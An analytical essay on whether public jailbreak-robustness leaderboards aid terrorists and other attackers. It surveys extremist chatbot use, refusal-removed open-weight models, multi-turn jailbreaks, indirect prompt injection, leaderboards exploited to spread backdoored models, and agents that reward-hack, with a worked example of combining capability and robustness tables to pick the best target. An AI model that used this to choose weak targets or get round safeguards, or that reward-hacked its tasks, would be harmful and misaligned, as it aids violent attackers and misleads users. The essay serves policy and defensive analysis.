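| Services that would answer | Average number tried without a ranking | Number tried with a perfect ranking |
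|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 of 6 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.75 | 1 |

At most, the ranking saves two and a half tries on average. The group also needs to test the models only once for each kind of request, because it can write down the result and pass it on. It then has a private ranking based on its own questions, which is likely to be more useful than a public one based on someone else's.

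Language is one reason for this. Bacon mentioned early research in which models refused far less often in Somali than in more widely spoken languages. Boko Haram apparently wrote mostly in English and Arabic. A group that writes in a language the testers didn't use can't be sure the published ranking holds in that language, but will quickly find out by trying the models.

The calculation assumes that the group has a request ready and only needs a model that will answer it. An attacker who has to search for a working jailbreak has more work to do, and FAR.AI's figures suggest that knowing how the models rank could cut that search by about two thirds. Failed attempts also risk suspension. Boko Haram's members had accounts suspended, and a group with few replacement accounts would value a way to avoid the strictest companies.

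Easy switching makes hiding a weak model's name less effective, but not useless, because some attackers have neither six subscriptions nor a trainer.

### Where attackers already get advice

Before the first public leaderboard appeared, far-right users were already exchanging tutorials on getting past the limits that developers put on chatbots (Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner, 2023, *Navigating Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). The same study found some urging others to build their own models.

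Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, described more recent activity in an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2026). In June 2025, Islamic State-Khorasan, the Islamic State branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, advised its supporters on which AI tools to use. Jihadist channels on the messaging app Telegram published lessons on encryption, data safety and avoiding AI surveillance. On another platform, Islamic State supporters discussed "dark" language models and asked one another how to use them.

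Advice of this kind can partly substitute for a ranking. An official recommendation from Islamic State-Khorasan probably influences its supporters more than a table from an American nonprofit would, even if nobody has tested the recommended tools carefully. But the supporters' questions about dark models are evidence that some would-be attackers lack information, and a clear public table might be useful to them.

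The most organised sharing that Neves and Klein recorded came from sovereign citizens, who believe they can opt out of the government's laws. They posted prompts and links to whole conversations, worked together to get chatbots to give the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), which is mostly about jihadists, repeats these observations but attributes them to extremists in general. GNET ties them to sovereign citizens, so they are weak evidence about people planning mass violence. Juelich's interviews are better evidence, because former members said they received everyday online help with jailbreaking from people linked to Islamic State.

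A shared transcript of a successful jailbreak gives an attacker the method as well as the target, which is a major advantage over a ranking. Attackers with little skill need the method more than the target, and a publisher can't keep the method from them by leaving model names out of a ranking.

A separate article for GNET (2025) found that some criminals had begun building their own language models instead of depending on mainstream chatbots, but that there was little evidence of terrorist chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorist groups will rely mainly on commercial and open-source tools rather than build advanced systems themselves.

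### Models with the refusals removed

An attacker can also avoid jailbreaking by downloading an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a test of 27 models, including two of these, by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based nonprofit that Hadley directs. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. The testers sent requests based on 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, with a stated purpose that was harmful, neutral or benign. They asked each question once, without a jailbreak, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

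The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers began with a refusal or warning but still gave the content. About a third of all answers gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning help the person could not have found with ordinary web searches. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Tech Against Terrorism gave the same figures in its 1 July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). Some later accounts are less careful. DW says in its introduction that about a third of chatbots might help, but the figure refers to a third of answers. DW also says that changing the stated purpose raised the share of usable answers from 32% to 42%. Hadley counts how often the models complied, and he reports a much larger difference, from 17% with the harmful purpose to 42% with the benign one.

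The two altered models also raised the overall average. If every model received the same number of requests, and all of the altered models' compliant answers counted as usable, the other 25 would average about 27%, compared with 32% for all 27. That is still high for a test in which nobody tried to get past the safeguards.

In a second test, the AI-security company Alice compared six models before and after someone had removed their refusals. The originals consistently refused dangerous requests, and the altered versions answered 96% to 100% of them. Alice sells protection against such misuse, so it has an interest in the result, but its figures are close to Tech Against Terrorism's.

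These altered models are easy to get. Hadley says that both models in his test were available from mainstream model repositories, and that neither came from the original developer. An attacker can download a finished copy without paying to make one. Hadley also cites earlier research in which removing the refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $200, which is about what FAR.AI's modelled attacker would spend on finding one universal jailbreak for the weakest of its four flagships.

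A robustness ranking of the original models is nearly useless to an attacker who takes this route. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in Tech Against Terrorism's test, but that result applies to the model as its developer released it, and an altered copy could behave quite differently. A table of the most capable open-weight models would be more useful to this attacker, and Hadley notes that public capability leaderboards appear within hours of a model's release.

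The press release from Tech Against Terrorism is a small public ranking, since it lists the lowest-placed models as well as the safest. But the most useful information in it for an attacker is probably that the altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An attacker who knows that has little reason to care about the order of the other 25.

### Why closed models are still worth attacking

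Altered models can't yet replace closed ones for every purpose. Removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse, and Hadley calls the result of removing them from the largest models uncertain. Those models are also too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI (no relation to the counter-extremism organisation), has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a joint British and American government evaluation that Hadley cites, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5.

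An attacker who needs that extra ability still has to get past a closed model's safeguards. Hadley warns that someone could run a large altered model as a paid online service from a country that permits it, so its users wouldn't need expensive hardware. They would still be limited to what the best open-weight model can do.

Convenience matters too. Hadley argues that an altered model running on a private computer is close to ideal for terrorists, because it is cheap and no company can watch them or close their account. This is a reasonable inference from what terrorists have liked about other technologies. But Boko Haram had dedicated staff, laptops and foreign trainers, and reports on Juelich's study still describe the group using ordinary chatbots through user accounts and paid subscriptions. DeepSeek and Meta had released open-weight models by then, so the group could have tried to run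 altered copies. It may not have known how, or may not have needed to, since the ordinary chatbots were giving it answers.

### The casual user, the organised group and the state

A lone attacker with one chatbot account is the most likely to lack the information in a ranking. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, but the figures don't show how those people chose their tools. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers who might once have relied on a human planner online have to some extent turned to AI, such as ChatGPT, for support. This suggests at least some of them use whatever product they already know.

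A person like this may not think of changing models after a refusal, and may not need to. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, models complied more than twice as often when only the stated purpose of the request changed, so someone who reworded a request to the same chatbot would often have succeeded. Someone who looked for another model might see a headline about a ranking, or might find an altered model first. Nobody seems to have measured which is more likely.

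Withholding model names from rankings could help against a lone attacker with few resources. Steph Guerra, a RAND Corporation researcher quoted in ADF Magazine, thinks that cutting off access to key materials and information may disrupt such a person. But the attacker could still find a weak model through news coverage of its failures, a friend's advice or a search for an "uncensored" chatbot.

An organised group like Boko Haram, with several subscriptions and outside help, would save a few attempts by using a ranking. A new group with no trainers would save more, but it would still have to learn how to get past the safeguards. Former members told Juelich that what held them back most was a shortage of people who were good at using AI. A ranking supplies only the choice of model, which is a small part of that expertise and the easier part.

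A state has the least use for a public ranking because it can pay testers, open as many accounts as it likes and run the largest open-weight models on its own hardware. Guerra says a well-funded group or a state programme is more likely to be put off by higher costs or a greater chance of being caught. A government agency could repeat FAR.AI's comparison to find the weakest flagship model for a few tens of thousands of dollars, a trivial sum for a weapons programme.

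### What the lack of a documented case can show

Neither Juelich's podcast account nor Tech Against Terrorism's two publications describe an attacker using a robustness ranking. The activity Moonshot's researchers recorded involves tips and shared conversations, not rankings. The claim that rankings help attackers is therefore an inference about what an attacker would do, with no known case to support it.

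That weakens the objection, but it is poor evidence that rankings are harmless. The leaderboards of 2026 are only months old, and court records and interviews with former members usually appear years after the events. Reading a public web page also leaves no trace in the chat logs that developers search for abuse, so the company whose model ranked last would see a new customer making harmful requests but not why the customer chose its model.

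A ranking could also reach attackers indirectly. If one of Boko Haram's foreign trainers had read a leaderboard and told a commander which chatbot to try, the commander would have remembered the trainer's advice. Even a long, careful interview with the commander might not reveal that a leaderboard was involved.

AI companies may already have better evidence. Google and SpaceXAI could check whether harmful requests to their models rose in the weeks after FAR.AI published its ranking, especially from new accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI could check whether the people they refused gave up sooner than before. An increase at one company wouldn't prove much, because news coverage or a new model release could also cause it. To see whether the same people had moved from a strong model to a weak one, someone would have to combine the companies' records. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman,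 a national security expert, has proposed a centre where AI companies and governments could share such information. She wants it to detect terrorist misuse in general, but the same records could show whether attackers had followed a ranking.

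## Are the rankings accurate enough to guide an attacker or a buyer?

The cases for and against publishing a ranking both depend on the ranking being roughly right. If the order were mostly noise, buyers and attackers who followed it would do no better than if they picked a model at random. The ranking would have little value and pose little danger, though it could still be unfair to the company whose model came last.

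### Single prompts and whole conversations

Cisco's May 2026 study is good evidence of how much the order of models can depend on the kind of attack. The researchers ran two tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting one model twice because they ran it with reasoning on and off. In the single-prompt test, each model answered each of 2,006 attack prompts once. In the conversation test, the attacker could continue after a refusal and adapt to the model's replies. That test covered 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

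Attack success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. Several models changed places:

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
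| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Single-prompt results can mislead both buyers and attackers about how models perform in conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally safe on single prompts, but in conversations, attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who saw only the single-prompt results would choose Nova Micro, but would do much better with Grok 4.1 Fast in a long conversation. Even a large gap can reverse. Nova 2 Lite failed about 12 times as often as GPT-5.4 on single prompts but only a third as often in conversations.

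Switching on reasoning roughly halved Grok 4.1 Fast's rate in conversations but hardly changed its rank. The other models were so far ahead that it was still among the three weakest.

Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With an average of 466 attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Six models scored between 11.16% and 13.53% in conversations, too close together to rank reliably. Nova 2 Lite's first place isn't certain either, because its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is only 3.3 points. The true margins are probably wider, since Cisco counts each of the almost five attacks in a conversation separately, and a model that has complied with one may well comply with the next.

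Cisco warns that the order could change with a new run or more attacks. It also tested the models without the extra filters a finished product might have and used many prompts chosen because they tend to work, so the rates don't show how often ordinary products fail.

### Testing a published rank

On 10 September 2026, 0DIN put GPT-5.4 first on its list of vulnerable models, with 492 successes in 1,385 attacks, and Grok 4.20 second, with 465 in 1,385. GPT-5.4 did worse on those attacks, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between describing the attacks someone ran and drawing a conclusion about attacks in general. Buyers and attackers need the general conclusion, because the attacks they face or use will differ from the ones tested.

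The rates are 35.5% and 33.6%, a difference of 1.9 points. The standard error is a measure of how far chance alone would typically move that difference. If the two sets of results are independent samples, it is:

√(0.355 × 0.645 ÷ 1,385 + 0.336 × 0.664 ÷ 1,385) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

The difference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 is only 1.1 times its standard error, and the usual convention requires about twice the standard error to treat a difference as more than chance. The 95% range for the true difference runs from GPT-5.4 being 5.5 points weaker to Grok 4.20 being 1.6 points weaker, so the order of the two models is not established.

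A paired test would be better, provided that 0DIN ran the same 1,385 attacks on both models. Some attacks work on almost everything and others on almost nothing, and comparing the models attack by attack removes that variation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses McNemar's test for this purpose. The test ignores attacks that worked on both models or on neither. If b attacks worked only on GPT-5.4 and c worked only on Grok 4.20, the test statistic is:

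(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

The published totals show that 27 more attacks worked on GPT-5.4 than on Grok 4.20, but not how many worked on both. McNemar's statistic passes the usual threshold of 3.84 only if 189 or fewer attacks worked on exactly one of the two models. If 384 attacks worked on both, then 108 worked only on GPT-5.4 and 81 only on Grok 4.20, which would be barely enough to establish the order. If 300 worked on both, the order would still be uncertain.

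The test requires the result of each attack on each model. 0DIN publishes only totals and its head-to-head counts of highly reliable attacks. It could release the missing data without revealing any prompts by numbering the attacks and listing whether each one worked on each model.

Results also vary between runs. In May, 0DIN's page for Claude Haiku 4.5 listed an average success rate of 14.63% over more than 560,000 tests but an official score of 13.8%. The 0.8-point difference is more than 40% of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

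A long table also makes false differences more likely, because readers compare every model with every other. A table of 26 models has 325 pairs. If all the models were equally weak, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about 16 apparent differences. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which audits models for malicious web links in their output, draws an arrow between two models only if a paired test shows that one is significantly safer. A publisher of jailbreak rankings could do the same, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of pairs.

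The larger gaps on 0DIN's list are much more reliable. The third model in September had a rate of 18%, about 15 points below the second, a gap of more than nine standard errors. The comparison isn't perfect, because the third model faced 1,683 attacks and the second faced 1,385, but the two sets of attacks would have to differ greatly to explain the gap. On 26 July, 0DIN's first two models were 16 points apart on the same number of attacks, which is also far more than chance would explain.

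### Where the public tables disagree

Running more attacks in a test would reduce random error, but two large tests can still disagree if they measure different things. The table compares four publishers' results for models from the same developers.

| Developer | FAR.AI, July | Cisco, conversations, May | 0DIN, September | F5 Labs, spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: joint strongest of 4 | Claude Opus 4.5: 2nd safest of 15 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 5th weakest of 26 | Claude Haiku 4.5: safest in April |
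| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: joint strongest of 4 | GPT-5.4: 10th safest of 15 | GPT-5.4: weakest of 26 | GPT-5.4: 4th safest in April |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2nd weakest of 4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 2nd weakest of 15 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 3rd weakest of 26 | Gemini 3 Pro: outside the top ten in March |
| xAI | Grok 4.5: weakest of 4 | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off: weakest of 15 | Grok 4.20: 2nd weakest of 26 | Grok 4.20: 6th safest in April |

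Google's models did poorly in all four tests. The results for OpenAI and xAI are much harder to reconcile, and different model versions can't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were the two weakest models on 0DIN's September list but among the six safest on F5 Labs' April table. F5 Labs still ranked GPT-5.4 fourth in the autumn.

The results for GPT-5.6 differ just as sharply. On 26 July, 0DIN listed it as the third weakest model, with 36% of attacks succeeding. Three days later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack. Both could be right, because 0DIN doesn't say which version of GPT-5.6 it tested, and FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks. A third of 0DIN's attacks could succeed against a model without any of them being universal.

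The date of a score also matters, because developers can change a closed model's safeguards without changing its name. An earlier Grok scored 17.94, and Grok 4.20 scored 89.61. F5 Labs said it couldn't tell whether the improvement was permanent or came from a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), which might change again.

An open-weight model's files stay the same, so it helps show how much of a change in score comes from the test. F5 Labs gave one such model, Qwen3.5-397B, scores of 92.37 in May, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August. Unless the company hosting the model changed something, the fall and recovery came from F5's test. Qwen ranked fifth or sixth in all four months because most other models' scores also fell and rose. A buyer who compared May's score with June's would have seen a decline that had little to do with the model.

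Grok 4.3 rose by 54 points on F5 Labs' index between July and August. Qwen rose by 12, so by the same comparison, changes in the test probably explain only part of Grok's jump. F5's archive also has identical tables for February and April, down to the second decimal place, but a different one for March. Either the February or the April table is probably there by mistake.

### Judges can change the order

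Two testers can also grade the same answers differently. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, then had one AI judge grade them under 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in the ranking depending on the wording, but DeepSeek V3 ranked last every time.

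Zhang's claim that both ends of the ranking are stable has better support in the data for the bottom than for the top. MiniMax M2 ranked first or tied for first under every wording. But when Zhang repeatedly drew new samples from the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 depended on the wording in about half of the samples.

Wording mattered much less for some of the most dangerous requests. The rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. This is somewhat reassuring about rankings that focus on weapons and hacking. But Zhang used no jailbreaks and had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate.

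A judge's errors do more damage when they fall unevenly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each answer half of the requests harmfully, and the judge is right about 80% of both systems' answers. It still reports rates of 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%:

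(0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 60%

(0.5 × 76%) + (0.5 × 16%) = 46%

That is a 14-point gap between two equally safe systems. Two judges made a similar error with the older Claude 2.1, often mistaking one of its safe ways of responding for harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. FAR.AI could do this in full only for its two weaker developers.

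Studies also define success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times and counted it as a success if any try worked, which gave a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on that model, with about 50 tries, although the judges weren't identical. A tester who allows many tries will get much higher rates than one who allows a single try, even with the same model and requests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges also use different definitions of a jailbreak, so results from different studies are difficult to compare.

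Rankings from tests of different risks may be almost unrelated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four tests of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and found that the four rankings agreed no better than random ones. The tests covered separate problems, including harmful tasks and hidden instructions that hijack an agent, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any of them was wrong. But a buyer can't assume that the model that ranks first on a jailbreak test is also the safest in other ways.

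### Deliberate manipulation

Developers also have an incentive to cheat, because a high rank can attract customers. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied rankings in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Using more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models, they simulated three ways to cheat: adding strategic votes, entering copies of other models, and choosing prompts that suit the favoured model. Each method could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combining them could raise one by up to 45. Gaining two or three places took less than 2% of the votes.

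The main jailbreak rankings use fixed sets of attacks, so fake votes can't change them, but training a model on public test prompts can. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that an attacker could use a good rank to spread a model with hidden harmful behaviour. They built such models for text, speech and images and kept their performance competitive on leaderboards. This kind of attacker relies on buyers trusting high-ranked models and doesn't need the low-ranked ones.

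They did not test jailbreak rankings, but the same risk could arise wherever a publisher accepts models from anyone and releases the test prompts. FAR.AI chooses the models itself and withholds the operational details of its attacks, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

### How much accuracy a buyer and an attacker need

A buyer choosing among several good models needs to know which is best, but an attacker only needs to know that one model is far weaker than the others, which takes much less evidence to show. A tester would need about 9,300 independent attacks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.9-point gap between the first two models in 0DIN's September ranking, but only about 140 per model for the 16-point gap in July.

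The gap between models in FAR.AI's test is larger still. If three of its 500 expert-built attacks were picked at random, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. None of the 500 was a universal jailbreak for either of the top two models. The order of the models was also the same under every method Timm and colleagues used to estimate the cost. Sampling error could not plausibly put Grok 4.5 level with Claude Fable 5 in that test, but in many of the other tables a few different answers could change the order of neighbouring models.

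Large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to hold when the attack method changes, but they don't always hold, as Nova 2 Lite's results show. A table based on single prompts could badly mislead an attacker who plans a long conversation. FAR.AI's ranking is most useful to someone whose methods are similar to FAR.AI's.

Buyers can use large gaps too. It is important for a bank to know that one model is far weaker than its rivals, even if nobody can tell it which of the three best models is the safest. Noise mostly removes the extra benefit of exact ranks among similar models. Publishers could therefore give the same grade to models that they can't reliably separate, and buyers would lose little, though this wouldn't hide a much weaker model from attackers.

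A misleading ranking can also harm a buyer more than an attacker. The attacker will get refusals and perhaps lose an account, but can try another model the same day. The buyer may sign a year's contract and discover the weakness only when someone exploits it.

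## Other AI tests whose published scores can guide misuse

In a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the model, and the victim may never have used it. Other AI tests measure weaknesses in systems that someone other than the attacker chose, or weaknesses that take no skill to exploit. These differences affect how much a published score helps an attacker and whether the people at risk can use it to protect themselves.

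### Prompt injection, where the victim chose the model

AI agents can read web pages, send email and make payments for their users. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The attack has to work on whatever model the user has chosen.

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, includes indirect prompt injection among its 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the least resistant 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports a rate of 64.7% for another weak model.

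These figures depend heavily on the number 15. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, the chance for a single attack would be:

1 − (1 − chance within 15 attacks)^(1/15)

That gives single-attack rates of about 0.16% for the strongest model and 17.4% for the weakest. These rates differ by a factor of about 110, compared with 41 for the published rates.

This conversion assumes that attempts are independent, which an older result suggests is fairly accurate for ten attempts but very inaccurate for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The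 assumption probably fails at 100 because some situations are much harder to attack than others. For 15 attempts, it should be good enough for a rough comparison.

A low score is only useful to an attacker who can reach people using that model. If an attacker hides an instruction on a public web page, the expected number of each model's agents hijacked is the number of visits they make multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds. If the strongest model's agents visited the page more than about 110 times as often as the weakest model's, the attacker would hijack more of the strongest model's agents. This attacker doesn't need a ranking, since every agent that reads the page is exposed to the instruction.

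The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), researchers at the security company Forcepoint say a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is low-risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target. A ranking of models doesn't show which permissions a company has given its agent.

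A ranking would be more useful for an attack on one organisation. An attacker who learned from a press release or job advertisement that a firm used a certain model could look up its score before deciding whether to attack. Someone may already be testing AI systems directly. Forcepoint found one hidden instruction on many sites that seemed to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems were vulnerable before a more serious attack. Unlike a public ranking, such a test finds vulnerable agents that are in use.

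Google scanned billions of web pages for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents. It found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of the other instructions were pranks, such as telling the agent to write like a bird. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

### The top of the table can help an attacker too

The US standards institute, NIST, analysed attacks from a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break models for prizes. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses therefore has a reason to practise on the most robust one. Breaking that model takes longer, but an attack that succeeds has a good chance of working on the victim's model too.

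This weakens one compromise available to publishers of jailbreak rankings, which is to list only the models that did well. For prompt injection, a top-ten list would hide the easiest targets but still show a patient attacker which model is best for practice. The list would add little for an attacker who could already guess that a large developer's flagship is well defended.

Even so, the case for publishing scores is stronger for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because the reader who can act on the score is often the person the attacker would harm. A bank can make its agents harder to hijack by switching to a more resistant model, but it can't stop attackers from jailbreaking a weak model, because they can open their own account with the model's developer.

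In an invented example, 100 firms use the weakest model, and each faces one attack. If each attack has a 17.4% chance of success, about 17 firms are compromised. If half of the firms read the ranking and switch to the strongest model, the expected number falls to about nine. The ranking would have to double the number of attacks on the firms that didn't switch to cancel that reduction. Those firms would be worse off, though, and so might their customers, who probably don't know which model handles their data.

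People may also not know that their AI agent has been hijacked. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which attackers tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed against some of them. Users who can't detect a hijacking can't learn from experience which models to avoid, so outside tests are especially valuable.

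Developers' own reports are a poor substitute because buyers can't compare them. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing), while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering only its connections to other services. Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. The developer that publishes the most detail also helps attackers the most, since separate results show which feature of a product is easiest to attack.

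### What Gray Swan publishes and keeps private

Gray Swan has a report on each of 78 models, containing all its results for that model, and anyone can download the data. It says it withholds the test items to keep them out of training data, where they would make later scores meaningless. It hides the models' names from contestants during its public competitions, then publishes the results by name. The page for the November contest names the hardest and the easiest model to break.

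Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. The chip company Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but the model with the 94.3% rate was Nvidia's own open-weight model, so the partnership evidently didn't prevent the publication of a bad result. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. On 2 December it added a prompt-injection result for the same model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protection. If so, Gray Swan is also using the tracker to advertise a remedy for the weakness it exposes.

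Even so, the warning is no less useful to people who run open-weight models. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told a reporter that a company hosting such a model itself would want to know that it is reasonably well behaved by default. The company doesn't have a developer's filters to block hidden instructions, and if it adds none of its own, it relies almost entirely on the model's own resistance, which the score measures.

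The tracker also has a benchmark for reward hacking, which is of almost no use to attackers. An agent is reward hacking when it cheats to get a good result without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked. Rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8% across 25 scenarios. This harms the user, who believes the work is finished. No attacker is choosing a target, so a publisher has little reason to hide the models' names.

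### Capability and robustness together

Some tests measure whether a model has the knowledge to help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. A high score means the model could be useful to an attacker if it complied, but doesn't show whether it would comply, which is what a robustness score measures. Someone could reasonably publish a table of either kind of score on the grounds that it leaves out half of what an attacker needs to know.

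But attackers can read both scores. In this invented example, the capability score is the share of difficult questions that a model answers correctly when it doesn't refuse. If attacks work equally well on all the questions and don't make the answers worse, an attacker can multiply the two scores to estimate how many correct harmful answers to expect.

| Model | Capability score | Attack success rate | Correct harmful answers per 100 attempts |
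|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 18 |
| C | 15% | 80% | 12 |
| D | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |

An attacker with only the capability table would choose Model A and be refused 98% of the time. One with only the robustness table would choose Model C, which answers readily but is usually wrong. An attacker with both tables can see that Model B is the best target.

Model B's real advantage over Model C is larger than 18 to 12. Model C gives 80 answers, of which 68 are wrong, and an attacker who needs a chatbot's help is unlikely to be able to tell which. Suppose a project has five steps, the attacker can't check any of them, and all five answers have to be right. The chance is the capability score multiplied by itself five times:

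- Model A: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%
- Model B: 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%
- Model C: 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.008%
- Model D: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

Model C is now nearly useless to an attacker, and a patient one might go back to Model A. Getting five answers from Model A would take about 250 attempts, compared with about 17 for Model B, but the result would be four times as likely to work. The best target depends on whether the attacker is short of time or knowledge. A group with an expert who can spot mistakes would do better with Model B, while a group without one might find Model A worth the extra effort and the greater risk of losing its accounts.

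A government can use the same table to decide where safeguards matter most. Model B is the obvious one to repair first. But Model A's safeguards also need protecting, because it is the most capable model. Each extra percentage point on its attack success rate would add 0.8 correct answers per 100 attempts, compared with 0.15 for the weaker Model C.

Reducing the detail in one table doesn't help much if the other is exact. If the capability test reported only which models scored above 50%, an attacker could still see that A and B qualified and learn from the robustness table that B was easier to break. Publishers could prevent this only by coordinating, and they may not know about one another's plans. Each can truthfully say that its own table is of limited use to an attacker, but nobody has decided whether the two should be public together.

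Gray Swan already puts much of this in one place. Its press release says its chemical and biological work assesses "model capabilities that could contribute to harmful chemical or biological applications", and two of its benchmarks measure how well safeguards against such misuse hold. Its site also appears to use scores from Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by general capability. General capability is only a rough guide to knowledge of weapons, but it would be enough to rule out a model like C or D.

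The headline safeguard scores can also make strong models look safer than they are. The scores give the chance that a single attempt gets through, but iAfrica reports that the tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. An attacker deciding whether a capable model is worth many attempts would need to know how quickly its safeguards weaken.

### A test of the chatbots people already have

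On 11 March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, and the broadcaster CNN published a much simpler test. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* says that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers based them on kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and the European Union.

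Eight of the ten chatbots were regularly willing to help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, and that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. The other five chatbots regularly willing to help were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Replika.

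Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. The researchers collected just over 700 responses, or about 70 for each chatbot. The margin of error for a chatbot that helped half the time is therefore about 12 percentage points either way, and probably more because several responses came from the same scenario. The test can easily distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helped from one that usually refused, but it can't rank the ones in the middle of the list.

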